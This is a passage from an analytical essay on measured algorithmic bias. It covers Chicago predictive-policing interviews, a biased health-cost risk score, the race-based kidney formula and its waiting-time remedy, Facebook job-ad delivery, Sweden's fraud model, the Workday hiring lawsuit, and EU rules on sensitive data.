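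Mayor Brandon Johnson shut ShotSpotter down in September 2024, after the interviews. The next year homicides fell by about 29% across the city and about 32% in the 12 neighbourhoods that had lost the sensors, according to WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System* (2026). Nobody can tell from these figures whether homicides would have fallen further with the sensors. The argument has continued, and on 18 November 2026 the City Council gave the city's chief procurement officer 30 days to award a contract for a replacement or explain the delay, as Fox 32's Joanie Lum reported in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement* (2026).

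### Refusing and using data

Ziosi and Pruss sorted the answers with a scheme adapted from Catherine D'Ignazio, an MIT researcher who studied Latin American activists. The activists use news reports and other sources to count feminicides, or gender-related killings of women. Their totals differed greatly from official statistics, according to MIT's *On Data Science and a Quest for Justice*. Their counts are an example of counterdata, which communities or researchers gather to challenge or complete official records.

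D'Ignazio calls the last stage of the activists' work "refusing and using data". They publish their numbers as a tactic in a larger struggle, but refuse to let quantification serve systems that cause harm. Northeastern University's *Counting Feminicide with Catherine D'Ignazio* lists five themes in this stage: repair, reframe, remember, revolt and reform. Ziosi and Pruss kept repair, reframe and reform, and added reject, reveal and reaffirm.

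The last of these reflects how different the two situations are. D'Ignazio's activists chose to collect their data and broadly agreed on its purpose. In Chicago, a university team produced the number, and anyone could use it, including the police.

| Use | Who mostly took it | What they thought caused the bias | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reform | Researchers and public officials | Badly allocated patrols, or prejudice in individual officers | Fairer patrols, training, transparency |
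| Reaffirm | Public-sector staff, especially police | Differences in crime | More police, better technology |
| Reject | Community organisations and some researchers | Racism in the system and its data | No predictive policing |
| Reveal | Researchers and community organisers | Police control over what gets recorded | Independent records of police and courts |
| Reframe | Community organisations | Segregation, racism and disinvestment | A different public understanding of crime |
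| Repair | Community organisations and some researchers | The same conditions | Investment and alternatives to policing |

Some people appear in several rows. For example, a senior researcher wanted better patrols and also thought the model was a poor way to get them.

Ziosi and Pruss relate these uses to an older argument about prisons and police. Abolitionists want society to stop relying on both and deal with the conditions that lead to violence. They often support what the philosopher André Gorz called non-reformist reforms, which start from what people need in the long run, even if the present system can't provide it. A reformist reform, such as moving ten patrols from a rich district to a poor one, accepts the system and tries to make it work better. Spending the patrols' budget on housing instead would be a non-reformist reform.

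Other cases are harder to classify. One re-entry organisation wanted the state to clear people's old criminal records, a demand Ziosi and Pruss class as non-reformist. A legislature could do that without changing much about the police or prisons, though it would also reduce their power over people's lives. Whether such a change counts as reformist seems to depend on what its supporters hope it will lead to.

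### Reform: better patrols and better officers

Three researchers, including the developer, saw the bias as a problem of where police go. The senior researcher said that people in violent neighbourhoods ask for more police, and that these places are somehow both over-policed and under-policed. A colleague thought that police deter crime by being present, even if they arrest nobody. The two officers also believed that residents wanted them there.

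Everyone who argued this way assumed that extra police do residents more good than harm, but not all of them assumed that the city should use the model. The developer did not want it to decide patrols directly, and one of the officers worried that such tools would keep his colleagues behind computers when policing is "a social job".

Other reformers blamed individuals. The county commissioner called implicit bias, or prejudice people hold without being aware of it, very damaging and said that everyone in the criminal justice system had to attend training. The measured bias gives little support to this remedy, which is also a standard answer to many other complaints about the police. The model has no information about individual officers, and its developers blamed a shortage of police. If they are right, training officers would not fix the shortage.

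A third kind of reform concerned transparency. One officer liked that the model was open source because the police could show they had nothing to hide, but he also dismissed accountability and transparency as "buzzwords". A community organiser thought publishing code made its makers more responsible for how others used it. The developer admitted that a company could turn the open code into a closed product.

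### Reaffirm: following the data

The officer who liked open source also gave the clearest example of using the bias to defend existing policing. He said that police go where the crime is, and that almost all the people involved are Black or Latino, as are the victims. He also said that the algorithm only works with the data. He accepted that the algorithm reflects the records, which he assumed represented crime accurately.

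This is a reasonable answer to someone whose only complaint is that police concentrate in Black neighbourhoods. It doesn't answer the developers' finding, because if police were only following crime, arrests in poor neighbourhoods would rise as crime rose there.

The line between "reaffirm" and "reform" is also unclear. Ziosi and Pruss count an officer's call for more police in high-crime areas as reaffirming the system, but they discuss very similar proposals from academics under "reform". They may be right that the officer was less interested in changing anything, but that is a judgement about his motives. He is also the only police officer they quote under "reaffirm", so his answers are evidence that an official can interpret the bias this way, but little evidence of how many do.

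### Reject: the data and the tool

A re-entry leader who had been through the criminal justice system said that nobody should use the tool "in any way, shape or form". The leader believed that the tool could not be neutral and that people who looked like the leader would suffer as a result. Several researchers distrusted police records more generally. One described law enforcement agencies in Louisiana that had recorded Latino people as white on tickets, which hid discrimination.

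Bad data are a good reason to doubt the model's predictions, but they also weaken the evidence of enforcement bias, because the developers found that bias in the same log. Someone who thinks the log is too unreliable for predicting crime can't accept the gap in arrests at face value. They can still reject the tool because they think no version could be neutral, but then the measured bias adds very little to their argument.

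People who reject the tool also need a view about what should replace it. Police without a predictive model still have to decide where to patrol, and they often send officers to "hot spots" of recorded crime. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared the two methods in a simulation of Baltimore. Over 300 days, predictive policing was more accurate and on average developed less bias, but its bias grew faster, so it might become the more biased method in a longer simulation. This is a single simulation of one city, but it suggests that dropping a biased tool could leave residents with something more biased. This is a weaker objection to abolitionists, who also oppose hot-spot policing.

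### Did the model show anything new?

Some people opposed the tool on practical grounds. The senior researcher called it "a pretty inefficient way" to improve police allocation, because people could reach the same conclusions without it. A member of a re-entry association said people with criminal records always face discrimination in jobs and housing, and that nobody needs an algorithm to know that this makes them more likely to reoffend.

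The researcher has a point, because Chicago's inequality was already known, and the developers' seasonal check, the most convincing part of their case, could have been done without the network. But the finding is more specific than the view that police treat poor neighbourhoods worse. Some people who thought they already knew about the bias may have had in mind something the model did not show. The objection about people with records fits the heat list better, because the new model predicts where crime will happen rather than who will commit it.

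The other practical complaint was that people could not understand the model. The senior researcher, who has a PhD and studies crime for a living, barely understood how the developers had reached their conclusion and thought it would be very hard to convince anyone else. Several community organisations also had trouble understanding it. This is a serious problem for using measured bias as evidence, because a residents' group that can't follow the method has to trust the people who made it and will struggle to defend the result at a public meeting if the police dispute it.

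One of the officers didn't understand the model either, but he took this to mean that "smarter minds" had built it. So the complexity may have been most convincing to the person who was already inclined to trust the technology. According to the developer, the team wanted a real problem to test their general method on, and crime came with plenty of data. This explains why they had not tried harder to be understood. For a residents' group, a simple table of arrests per crime in each neighbourhood would be much easier to explain and probably just as useful.

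### Reveal: records about the police

Several researchers and organisers wanted to scrutinise the police and courts instead. Grassroots groups send people to watch them and record what official files leave out. One research group used freedom-of-information requests to build and publish its own dataset on police misconduct in Chicago. It also worked with victims of police violence to train a simple classifier on residents' complaints. The official files used categories such as "operation and personnel violation", but the classifier grouped together families who described similar treatment, which gave the researchers a picture of police habits rather than isolated bad officers.

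Counterdata, such as complaints about police, can have the same kind of distortion as arrest records. People who fear retaliation or think complaining is pointless won't file a complaint. If residents of one district complain half as often about the same conduct, its police will appear better behaved. Counterdata are most convincing when someone can compare them with another source, such as court files or video.

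Ziosi and Pruss describe enforcement bias as one type of evidence that organisations used in this work, but the examples they give come from other sources. The groups could have gathered their records even if nobody had built the Chicago model.

### Reframe and repair: the conditions behind crime

Many interviewees from community organisations thought that a debate about patrols overlooked the underlying causes. They traced both crime and its policing to segregation and decades of disinvestment in Black and Latino neighbourhoods. One compared the criminal justice system to a hospital with only an emergency room. Several said the public first had to acknowledge the harm that existing systems had done. The county commissioner who recommended implicit bias training shared this diagnosis, describing Chicago as two different cities.

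Reframing means changing what people think the problem is, and repair means trying to address it. A community organiser suggested asking how the information could help build healthy communities, instead of how to reduce violence and crime. In a later essay, Ziosi proposes that policymakers could use evidence of bias to argue for investment in housing, education and healthcare.

Even people who agreed about the cause disagreed about the remedy. A re-entry organisation wanted to clear criminal records, while a researcher wanted to make police and the state more accountable. Another organisation wanted to improve health and reduce poverty. A public-sector contractor also blamed social conditions, but proposed moving people out of dangerous areas or reclaiming those areas with sports competitions and barbecues.

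These proposals assume that disinvestment causes both the crime and the uneven policing, and that reversing it would make people safer. That may well be true, but the model isn't evidence for it, because it can't estimate what better housing would do. Supporters would need separate evidence that their programmes work. They would also need an answer for residents who face shootings now, since new housing takes years.

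### How much can 18 interviews show?

The study is good evidence that people can draw conflicting lessons from enforcement bias, but poor evidence of how common each lesson is. Only 29% of the people approached took part, and the researchers found many of them through referrals from earlier interviewees. Two of the 18 had themselves been through the criminal justice system, and another seven worked directly with people who had. The researchers did not aim to include residents with no connection to an organisation.

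Ziosi and Pruss did not pay anyone for an interview. One participant who worked with people returning from prison refused to suggest others, explaining that academics exploit the community by asking people to relive trauma and then never coming back. The researchers acknowledge this ethical problem. It also affected their sample, because they relied on referrals and this participant could have led them to more of the people whose knowledge they most wanted to include.

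They also say openly that they oppose the development of this tool or any like it. Both of them sorted the interviews into themes, so their opinions could have influenced the categories, and the officer probably would not have chosen the label "reaffirm" for his own view. But they looked for evidence against their themes, and they report plenty of detail that complicates their account, including an officer's doubts about predictive policing and disagreements among community organisations. Later summaries leave out some of this detail. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, by Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), describes the study as a contrast between communities that wanted liberation and healing and officials who reaffirmed existing power.

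### Whose knowledge should lead?

Ziosi and Pruss draw on standpoint theory, which holds that people's social position affects what they can know, to conclude that the interests and knowledge of communities affected by incarceration should come first. On this view, people with a history of being repressed are more likely to notice injustices that others take for granted. Officials and academics, among whom Ziosi and Pruss include themselves, may support an unjust system because they are so far from its effects. Ziosi and Pruss also argue that a response centred on the affected communities would rule out crime prediction tools.

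The basic claim is plausible, since someone the police have stopped many times knows things about stops that are never recorded. Jorgensen and colleagues also cite Haque and others' study of a crime-mapping application, in which community members were more likely than experts to question the tool's purpose rather than its technical details.

Their own workshop in the UK gives less support to the stronger claim. They brought together 15 police, 11 community representatives and four academics to judge 13 uses of AI in policing, with a focus on racial bias. All four groups that rated tools that predict whether a person will reoffend considered the risk unacceptable. But all three groups that rated hotspot mapping, which is closer to the Chicago model, put it at medium risk, meaning police could use it in specific contexts with rigorous checks. Participants objected to its reliance on arrest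 data and agreed that more arrests were not a worthy goal in themselves. They were more optimistic about using the maps to coordinate other public services.

The workshop is only a partial test of how affected communities would respond, because half of the participants were police, every group was mixed, and most of the community representatives had already worked with a national police plan on race. A group without police might well have been harsher. Still, the workshop makes it hard to assume that involving these communities will always lead to rejection.

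Chicago's communities are divided too. One community worker told Ziosi that many older Black residents ask for more police when they worry about safety because they don't know of any other tool. That may be true of some, but others may know the alternatives and want police as well, or doubt that the alternatives will arrive.

Recent evidence on gunshot detection shows this disagreement more clearly. WTTW News' *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System* (2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,108 Chicago adults. Black and Latino participants, and people on the South, West and Southwest Sides, were more likely to support such a system than white participants and people on the North and Northwest Sides, and were less worried about unintended consequences. Overall, 69% expected faster police responses and 52% expected more unjustified arrests, so many people must have expected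 both. In a nonbinding referendum that November, just over 72% of voters supported bringing the technology back, according to *Gunshot detection wins overwhelming support in Chicago* (Hecke, 2026).

These results don't transfer directly to crime prediction. A shot detected by a microphone may already have hit someone, so it is a stronger reason to send police than a forecast is. The groups in the poll are also much broader than the people affected by incarceration whom Ziosi and Pruss have in mind. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that affected communities simply oppose police technology.

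Standpoint theory can't easily settle the matter, because people on both sides have the kind of experience its proponents value. The mother of someone who was shot and a person who has spent years in prison both know things that a professor doesn't, and they may be the same person. Many standpoint theorists reply that people achieve a standpoint by thinking together about their position, not just by occupying it. An organiser might then understand the system better than a neighbour who has never discussed it. But this reply is circular if the only sign that people have thought hard enough is that they reject the police.

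Ziosi and Pruss face a version of this difficulty. They heard from people with direct experience of incarceration that AI is inherently racist. They criticise this belief as too one-dimensional and recommend that future research help participants resist such narratives. The advice is sensible, but it means someone other than the participants is already judging which of their beliefs count as knowledge.

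Residents disagree about several questions, which are best considered separately. People who have been stopped know best what a stop is like. Their experience is less useful for estimating whether another patrol would prevent shootings, which requires comparing places or periods with more and fewer patrols. How many bad stops a neighbourhood should accept to prevent one shooting is a question of values, and people with the same history can reasonably disagree about it.

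A simpler argument for giving affected communities the leading role is that they have to live with the result, whether or not they know more than anyone else. But by that argument, the residents who want more police should have as much of a say as the organisers who don't, and a study would have to reach both. The study could also test the community worker's explanation by offering residents a choice between another patrol and the same money spent on housing, jobs or violence prevention.

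## Has measured bias brought remedies to the people it disadvantages?

The people interviewed in Chicago were discussing a model that no police department had deployed. Four other disputes concerned systems that already affected people: a score American hospitals used to decide who was offered extra care, a formula that set some kidney patients back in a queue, Facebook's delivery of job advertisements, and a Swedish model that selected parents for fraud checks. In each case someone measured the bias, so we can ask who used the measurement and whether anyone was better off afterwards.

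### Health costs in place of health needs

Many American health systems run care management programmes for patients with complicated illnesses, who get extra appointments and help from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the largest of these tools in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*.

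The researchers had the scores, the inputs, the outcome the software was built to predict, and the patients' medical records. Outside auditors rarely get this data. The sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that cutoff, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker, on average, to get the same score.

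The software did not use race. It predicted patients' medical costs for the next year as a proxy for need, and it predicted them well, since Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias only when they compared the scores with patients' health. Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs even though it predicted their costs accurately.

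The study gives two very different estimates of how much a better score would help. In one simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%, but the simulation used records of how ill people turned out to be, which no software has in advance. The researchers also trained new models on the same data. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total costs and 26.7%, nearly double, when it predicted chronic conditions. This second comparison is a better guide to what a hospital could expect from changing the target variable.

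After the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Together they tried an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This was a test on existing records, and they still had to turn the new index into a product and persuade hospitals to use it.

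New York's insurance and health regulators demanded that UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum developed the algorithm, stop using it or provide evidence against the study. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, the company had said when the study came out that the score was only one of many things hospitals were meant to consider, the most important being the doctor's knowledge of the patient. The study had already tested how much this helped and found that doctors corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients the hospital enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if it had chosen at random among patients with similar scores and 29.2% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health.

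There is much better evidence that the remedy works than that patients received it. In written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) credited two senators' letters to insurance executives with "a great impact", but added that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use. KFF Health News' *Senators Weigh Whether Health Care AI Needs a Leash* reports that he told the hearing it was unclear whether this particular algorithm was still on the market. His testimony gives no count of patients who gained a place because of the research.

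Even a complete correction would have left the $1,801 gap in place, at least at first. The score determines who gets help from the programme, but the gap in spending has other causes. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that these include poor transport, pressure from jobs and childcare, mistrust of doctors and discrimination by them. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers assigned them a Black doctor. A health system that treated the gap as evidence of these problems might try to recruit more Black doctors or open clinics in the evening. The manufacturer could do neither, and New York's demand concerned the manufacturer's software.

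### Waiting for a kidney

Doctors use creatinine, a waste product in the blood, to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. A lower estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, means worse kidney function. For years, the usual American formulas gave a Black patient a higher eGFR than a non-Black patient with the same creatinine level, age and sex. HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* puts the difference at about 16% to 18%. The adjustment came from studies in the 1990s that found more creatinine in Black participants and attributed it to greater muscle mass.

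This mattered because an American patient who is not yet on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant only when the eGFR falls to 20. If a blood test gives a white patient an eGFR of 18, that patient's waiting time can begin. A Black patient with the same test result has 16% added to the estimate, which raises it to 20.9, so that patient has to wait until the kidneys get worse.

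Anyone who read the formula could see that it adjusted for race, so no audit was needed to find the source of this gap. In 2021 two leading kidney organisations recommended a version without the adjustment. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, prohibited race-based formulas from 27 July 2022, according to *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024).

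That ban helped people whose kidneys would fail later, but it didn't restore the waiting time that Black patients already in the queue had lost. From 5 January 2023, a second policy required transplant programmes to look for Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed and ask the OPTN to backdate their waiting time, as described in UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. In the first six months, UNOS counted 506 transplants among people with corrected times, though some of them would have received a kidney anyway.

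HealthDay (2026) summarises the latest national figures, from a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 candidates got back a total of 51,061 years. The median gain was 1.7 years and the mean was 2.4, so some candidates must have gained far more than the median.

More waiting time helps candidates only if it leads to a kidney. The researchers compared transplant rates with the trend before the policy and found an increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates. Among everyone else, the change was 0.6, too small to distinguish from chance, so a general rise in the supply of kidneys is less likely to explain the result. However, the ban on the old formula had started only about five months before the second policy, so the increase could include some of the ban's effect.

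If the number of kidneys had stayed the same, every extra transplant for a Black candidate would have meant one fewer for someone else. Black candidates made up 31.1% of the 181,314 people in the study, so an increase of 5.3 per 1,000 among them would have required a fall of roughly 2.4 per 1,000 among the others. The study instead estimated a small rise for the others, which is encouraging, although a slight loss spread over so many people would be hard to detect.

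After the initial increase, transplant rates fell slightly each month in both groups. Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive that the policy had made up for a past wrong, and that the remaining challenge was getting people onto the list at all. Backdating does not help patients who were never referred to a specialist, and Boston Medical Center notes that the old formulas delayed those referrals too.

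Some eligible candidates also missed out on extra waiting-time credit because of gaps in their records. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* followed 274 eligible Black patients at one transplant centre. Only 109 of them, about 40%, were credited with extra waiting time, while 104 lacked the laboratory results needed to show when they would have qualified. Another 26 had already had a transplant, 26 had come off the list and nine had died. This centre's rate may be unusual, but the requirement for old blood tests is likely to be hardest on people who saw doctors least often, so unequal access to care could reduce the number of patients the remedy helps.

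In June 2025, OPTN (2025) confirmed that programmes must still assess every registered kidney candidate after the first round of checks, and gave them until 11 September 2026 to finish notifying those who had joined the list since 4 January 2024. Other fields have followed the kidney specialists, and KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a growing number of medical specialties and institutions abandoning race-based tools. The kidney reforms are unusual in both removing race from a tool and compensating people for its past use.

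### Job advertisements on Facebook

Even when an employer opens a Facebook job advertisement to everyone, Facebook's software decides which users see it. The campaign group Global Witness tested this by placing job advertisements without choosing a gender and checking who saw them. In its first British test, in 2021, 96% of the people who saw an advertisement for mechanics were men, and 95% of those who saw one for nursery nurses were women. The group later ran similar tests in other countries, including the Netherlands and France, and took the results to those countries' equality bodies.

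On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta, Facebook's owner, had indirectly discriminated by gender. Indirect discrimination in Dutch and EU law is roughly the counterpart of disparate impact. According to the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, Global Witness's research was enough to establish a presumption of discrimination. Meta then had to disprove it or justify the difference. This rule helps outsiders, who can measure what a system does but cannot inspect it. Dotto reported in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the Institute also found Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm.

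France's Defender of Rights reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, which Meta rejected (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025). According to a longer version of the story on LexisNexis, the Defender recommended measures to make job advertising non-discriminatory and gave Meta three months to report on them. Meta said it was considering its options.

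Neither body could order Meta to change anything. Their findings publicly established that the complaint was well founded, and may help in a later lawsuit or persuade a regulator with more power. But there seems to be no published measurement showing that Dutch or French women now see more job advertisements for mechanics.

The technology was probably not the obstacle. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* compares the Dutch opinion with a housing case brought by the US Justice Department. In the court-supervised settlement of that case in 2022, Meta agreed to build a system that compares the people who have seen an advertisement with everyone eligible to see it, then adjusts delivery to make the two groups more alike. Job advertisements differ from housing advertisements in some ways, but Meta had at least shown that it could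 correct a skewed audience when it had to.

A correction would let women find out that a job in a garage existed, though it would not guarantee them the job. People who never see an advertisement do not know they have missed it, so it is hard to see how this bias would come to light unless someone counted who was shown the advertisements.

### Sweden's fraud checks

Sweden pays a temporary benefit to parents who stay at home with a sick child. The Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, used machine learning to score applicants and choose some for fraud investigations. These investigations can leave people without money they are entitled to. The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports asked for information about the system in October 2021 and was immediately refused. Lighthouse Reports (2024) describes three years of mostly rejected requests and two trips to court before it and the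 newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* obtained unpublished data on thousands of applicants.

Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* reports that the model was more than 1.5 times as likely to select women as men. People with a foreign background, a below-median income or no degree were also overrepresented.

The ratio of 1.5 could have had an innocent explanation if women made more mistakes on their applications. The journalists could test this because they had results from a random sample, in which the model played no part in choosing whom to check. The invented districts of North and South lacked this kind of outside comparison. In the sample, women made mistakes about as often as men, a ratio of about 1, so the extra suspicion of women came from the agency's model or the records behind it. A random sample is expensive, since most of the people checked have done nothing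 wrong, but it may be a fraud department's most valuable tool for checking whether its model is fair.

The findings came out on 27 November 2024, and Amnesty International's *Sweden* (2024) called the same day for the agency to stop using the system. Sweden's data protection authority intervened in June 2025, and the agency then suspended the model, according to Computer Weekly. The authority's intervention came three years and eight months after the first refused request.

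Future applicants benefited most directly from the suspension. It does not by itself compensate parents who went without money during an unjustified investigation. Nobody can tell how fair the checks are now without knowing what replaced the model. If officials choose cases by instinct, they might select women just as often as the model did. As in Austria, a data protection authority stopped a government model after complaints about bias, but the legal argument in Austria had little to do with the bias.

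### From a gap to a legal claim

None of the changes in these four cases came from a disparate-impact lawsuit. American law does, however, let the people affected demand a remedy themselves, which the other routes mostly did not. In an employment case, much of the work comes before the employer has to justify anything, because the workers must first turn a disparity into evidence that a court will accept.

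Suppose a screening tool considers 200 applicants over 40 and 200 younger ones. It passes 76 of the older applicants, or 38%, and 100 of the younger ones, or 50%. The older group's rate is 76% of the younger group's, which is below the 80% that American regulators use as a warning sign. A court will also want to know whether the gap could be due to chance. If the tool were equally likely to pass everyone, a gap of 12 points or more would occur only about 1.5% of the time with groups of this size. With 50 people in each group, it would occur about 23% of the time.

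That is why the number of people in a case matters. An applicant with one rejection has no gap to show. Even 100 rejections from different companies prove little unless the applicant knows how those companies treated other applicants. The workers also have to choose the right comparison. If the older applicants in the example had applied mainly for jobs with more competition, some of the 12 points would disappear once a statistician compared people who applied for the same jobs. Finally, the workers have to connect the gap to a specific practice, such as the screening tool, even though a recruiter may have made some of the rejections.

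Age claims are further complicated because the employer can defend itself by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, which is easier than showing that the practice was necessary.

Since April 2025 the federal government has largely withdrawn from this area. An executive order that month directed agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement low priority. In September 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles workers' complaints, told its staff to close cases that relied only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive its funding. The June 2026 memo mentioned earlier continued this withdrawal.

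Workers can still sue over disparate impact, because Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 and a president cannot remove it by order. But they have lost the help of an agency with the power to demand a company's data, which an individual can rarely replace. The loss may be greater for people affected by policing. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2001, private citizens have been unable to sue over unequal effects alone under the law that covers organisations with federal funding, including many police departments, so they relied mainly on an agency to enforce it. Chicago residents who believed that the enforcement bias in the model was real would find it much harder to bring a federal claim over it than a group of rejected job applicants would.

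States and cities have adopted some protections. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. New York City requires employers to obtain a bias audit of automated hiring tools and can fine them up to $1,500 a day for each violation. Such a requirement helps only if someone checks that companies comply, and a state audit in December 2025 criticised the city's enforcement.

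### Where *Mobley v. Workday* stands

The largest American test of these ideas began in 2023, when Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, whose software employers use to manage job applications. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening* (Hale, 2026) reports his claim that the company's screening tools blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers considered him. The original suit alleged discrimination based on race, age and disability, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026).

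Workday doesn't hire people for its customers, so the first dispute was whether it could be held responsible. In 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she preliminarily approved a collective case on age discrimination, so that other applicants could be told about it and join. In June 2026 she again refused to dismiss claims against the company, according to Sellers's *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026). By September the plaintiffs were also asking to bring a class action, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026).

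More than 15,000 people have joined the age case against Workday. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up that case and to reject the proposed classes covering race, sex, age and disability. In the two filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says the classes would cover millions of applicants to hundreds of employers over six years. It names three tools, which two companies built with different data and which each customer can configure or switch off. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the age case.

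The last argument could be difficult for the plaintiffs to answer. To belong to the collective, a person must have been "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" by the AI, but applicants seldom know whether that happened. Workday and its customers have the records that could show whether it did. If the judge treats each customer's settings as a separate practice, the plaintiffs might have to prove thousands of small gaps instead of one large one, and many of those gaps would be too small to distinguish from chance. But if the settings did differ, an average across all customers might hide employers who treated older applicants well.

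The next hearing is on 9 March 2027, according to Mills. If Workday wins it, the age case would split into individual suits. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated, and no applicant has received a remedy after almost four years. Still, the case has established that applicants can sue a software vendor when its customers reject them, which might encourage other vendors to test their products.

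### Sensitive data and European law

To measure a gap between two groups, an analyst has to know who belongs to each. European law makes this harder for some groups than for others. The GDPR prohibits organisations from processing data on ethnicity, health, religion, sexual orientation and a few other sensitive subjects unless an exception applies. This prohibition doesn't cover sex or age. Global Witness and the Swedish journalists could therefore compare women with men more easily than anyone could have compared ethnic groups. The Swedish data covered foreign background, which is related to ethnicity but not the same.

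The EU's AI Act added an exception that, in its original form, let providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, process sensitive data if this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers first had to consider whether other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work instead. If not, they had to limit who could see the sensitive data, record why they needed it, avoid passing it on and delete it once they had corrected the bias.

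The 2026 amendment extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, but kept the requirement of strict necessity. The extension helps because an organisation that uses a model often sees its effects more clearly than the company that built it. A hospital, for example, might find that a tool works badly for an ethnic minority among its patients, even if it performed well in the developer's tests.

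The exception permits companies to look for bias but gives outsiders, such as journalists, no right to the companies' data. It applies only when the purpose is to detect and correct bias in an AI system, so anyone who wants to study disparities in general, or to use the bias as evidence about society, would need another legal basis. Companies must also delete the data afterwards, which protects people's privacy but may prevent a later auditor from repeating the calculation.

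### Why did some cases go further?

| | Decision | Who could change it | Who could make them | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health score | Who gets extra care | The manufacturer and hospitals | State regulators, perhaps | A correction worked in tests, but many similar tools were still in use in 2024 |
| Kidney formula | When waiting time begins | Transplant programmes | The OPTN | 21,119 people got time back by June 2025 |
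| Facebook | Who sees a job advertisement | Meta | Neither equality body | Two findings against Meta, which rejected the French one |
| Swedish model | Whom to investigate | The Social Insurance Agency | The data protection authority | The agency suspended the model |

Perhaps measured bias leads to a remedy when people can name a decision, the body responsible for it and something that body could do instead. The kidney case fits this well, because people knew which formula had delayed patients and which organisation set the rules, and a programme could remedy the delay by correcting a date. In Sweden, the remedy was to switch off a model.

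But people could also name all three in the two cases with less evidence of a remedy. The health score's manufacturer had itself tested a partial correction, and Meta had already built something similar for housing advertisements. The hypothesis may describe what a remedy requires, but it cannot explain why only two of these cases have a remedy on record.

Remedies may have depended more on whether anybody could force the responsible body to act. The OPTN could impose a rule on every transplant programme in the country, and the Swedish authority had legal power over how the agency used personal data. The Dutch and French bodies could only make findings and recommendations. Meta's housing settlement supports this, since the same company agreed to change its system when it faced a federal lawsuit. New York's regulators are harder to classify, because they told UnitedHealth that the discrimination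 was unlawful, but it is not clear how far they pursued it.

Other explanations are plausible. The two cases with clear results involved a public agency and a national transplant system, while the other two involved private companies with products to sell. Kidney specialists already agreed that the old formula was wrong before the OPTN banned it, so compulsion may have mattered less than it appears. A remedy may also be easier when it requires little of the responsible body. Four cases are too few to distinguish between these explanations.

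The four cases also cannot prove that the three conditions are necessary. All are well known, partly because somebody persisted until there was a result to report. A researcher who found a similar bias and received no reply would probably not appear in such a list, and neither would a company that quietly fixed its model. A fair test would list the audits that found bias in a given period and, before anyone looked at the outcomes, record whether each identified a decision, a responsible body and a remedy. It should include cases like Chicago's, where the suspected cause spans police deployment, housing and decades of disinvestment. If affected people did just as well in those cases, the hypothesis would be wrong.

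The test would also need to count the people helped, because changing a model doesn't necessarily help anyone. Of these four cases, only the kidney policy has a national count of people who received a remedy. Even there, at one centre, almost as many patients had missing laboratory records as received extra time.

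## Does showing people a disparity make them want to reduce it?

The kidney policy reached patients because the OPTN could order every transplant programme to follow it. Where nobody has that power, supporters of a remedy have to persuade voters or officials, and they often start by publishing the disparity, assuming that people who see it will want to reduce it. Psychologists have tested this assumption with figures on prisons, COVID-19 and hiring, and some participants became less willing to act.

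### Prisons and petitions

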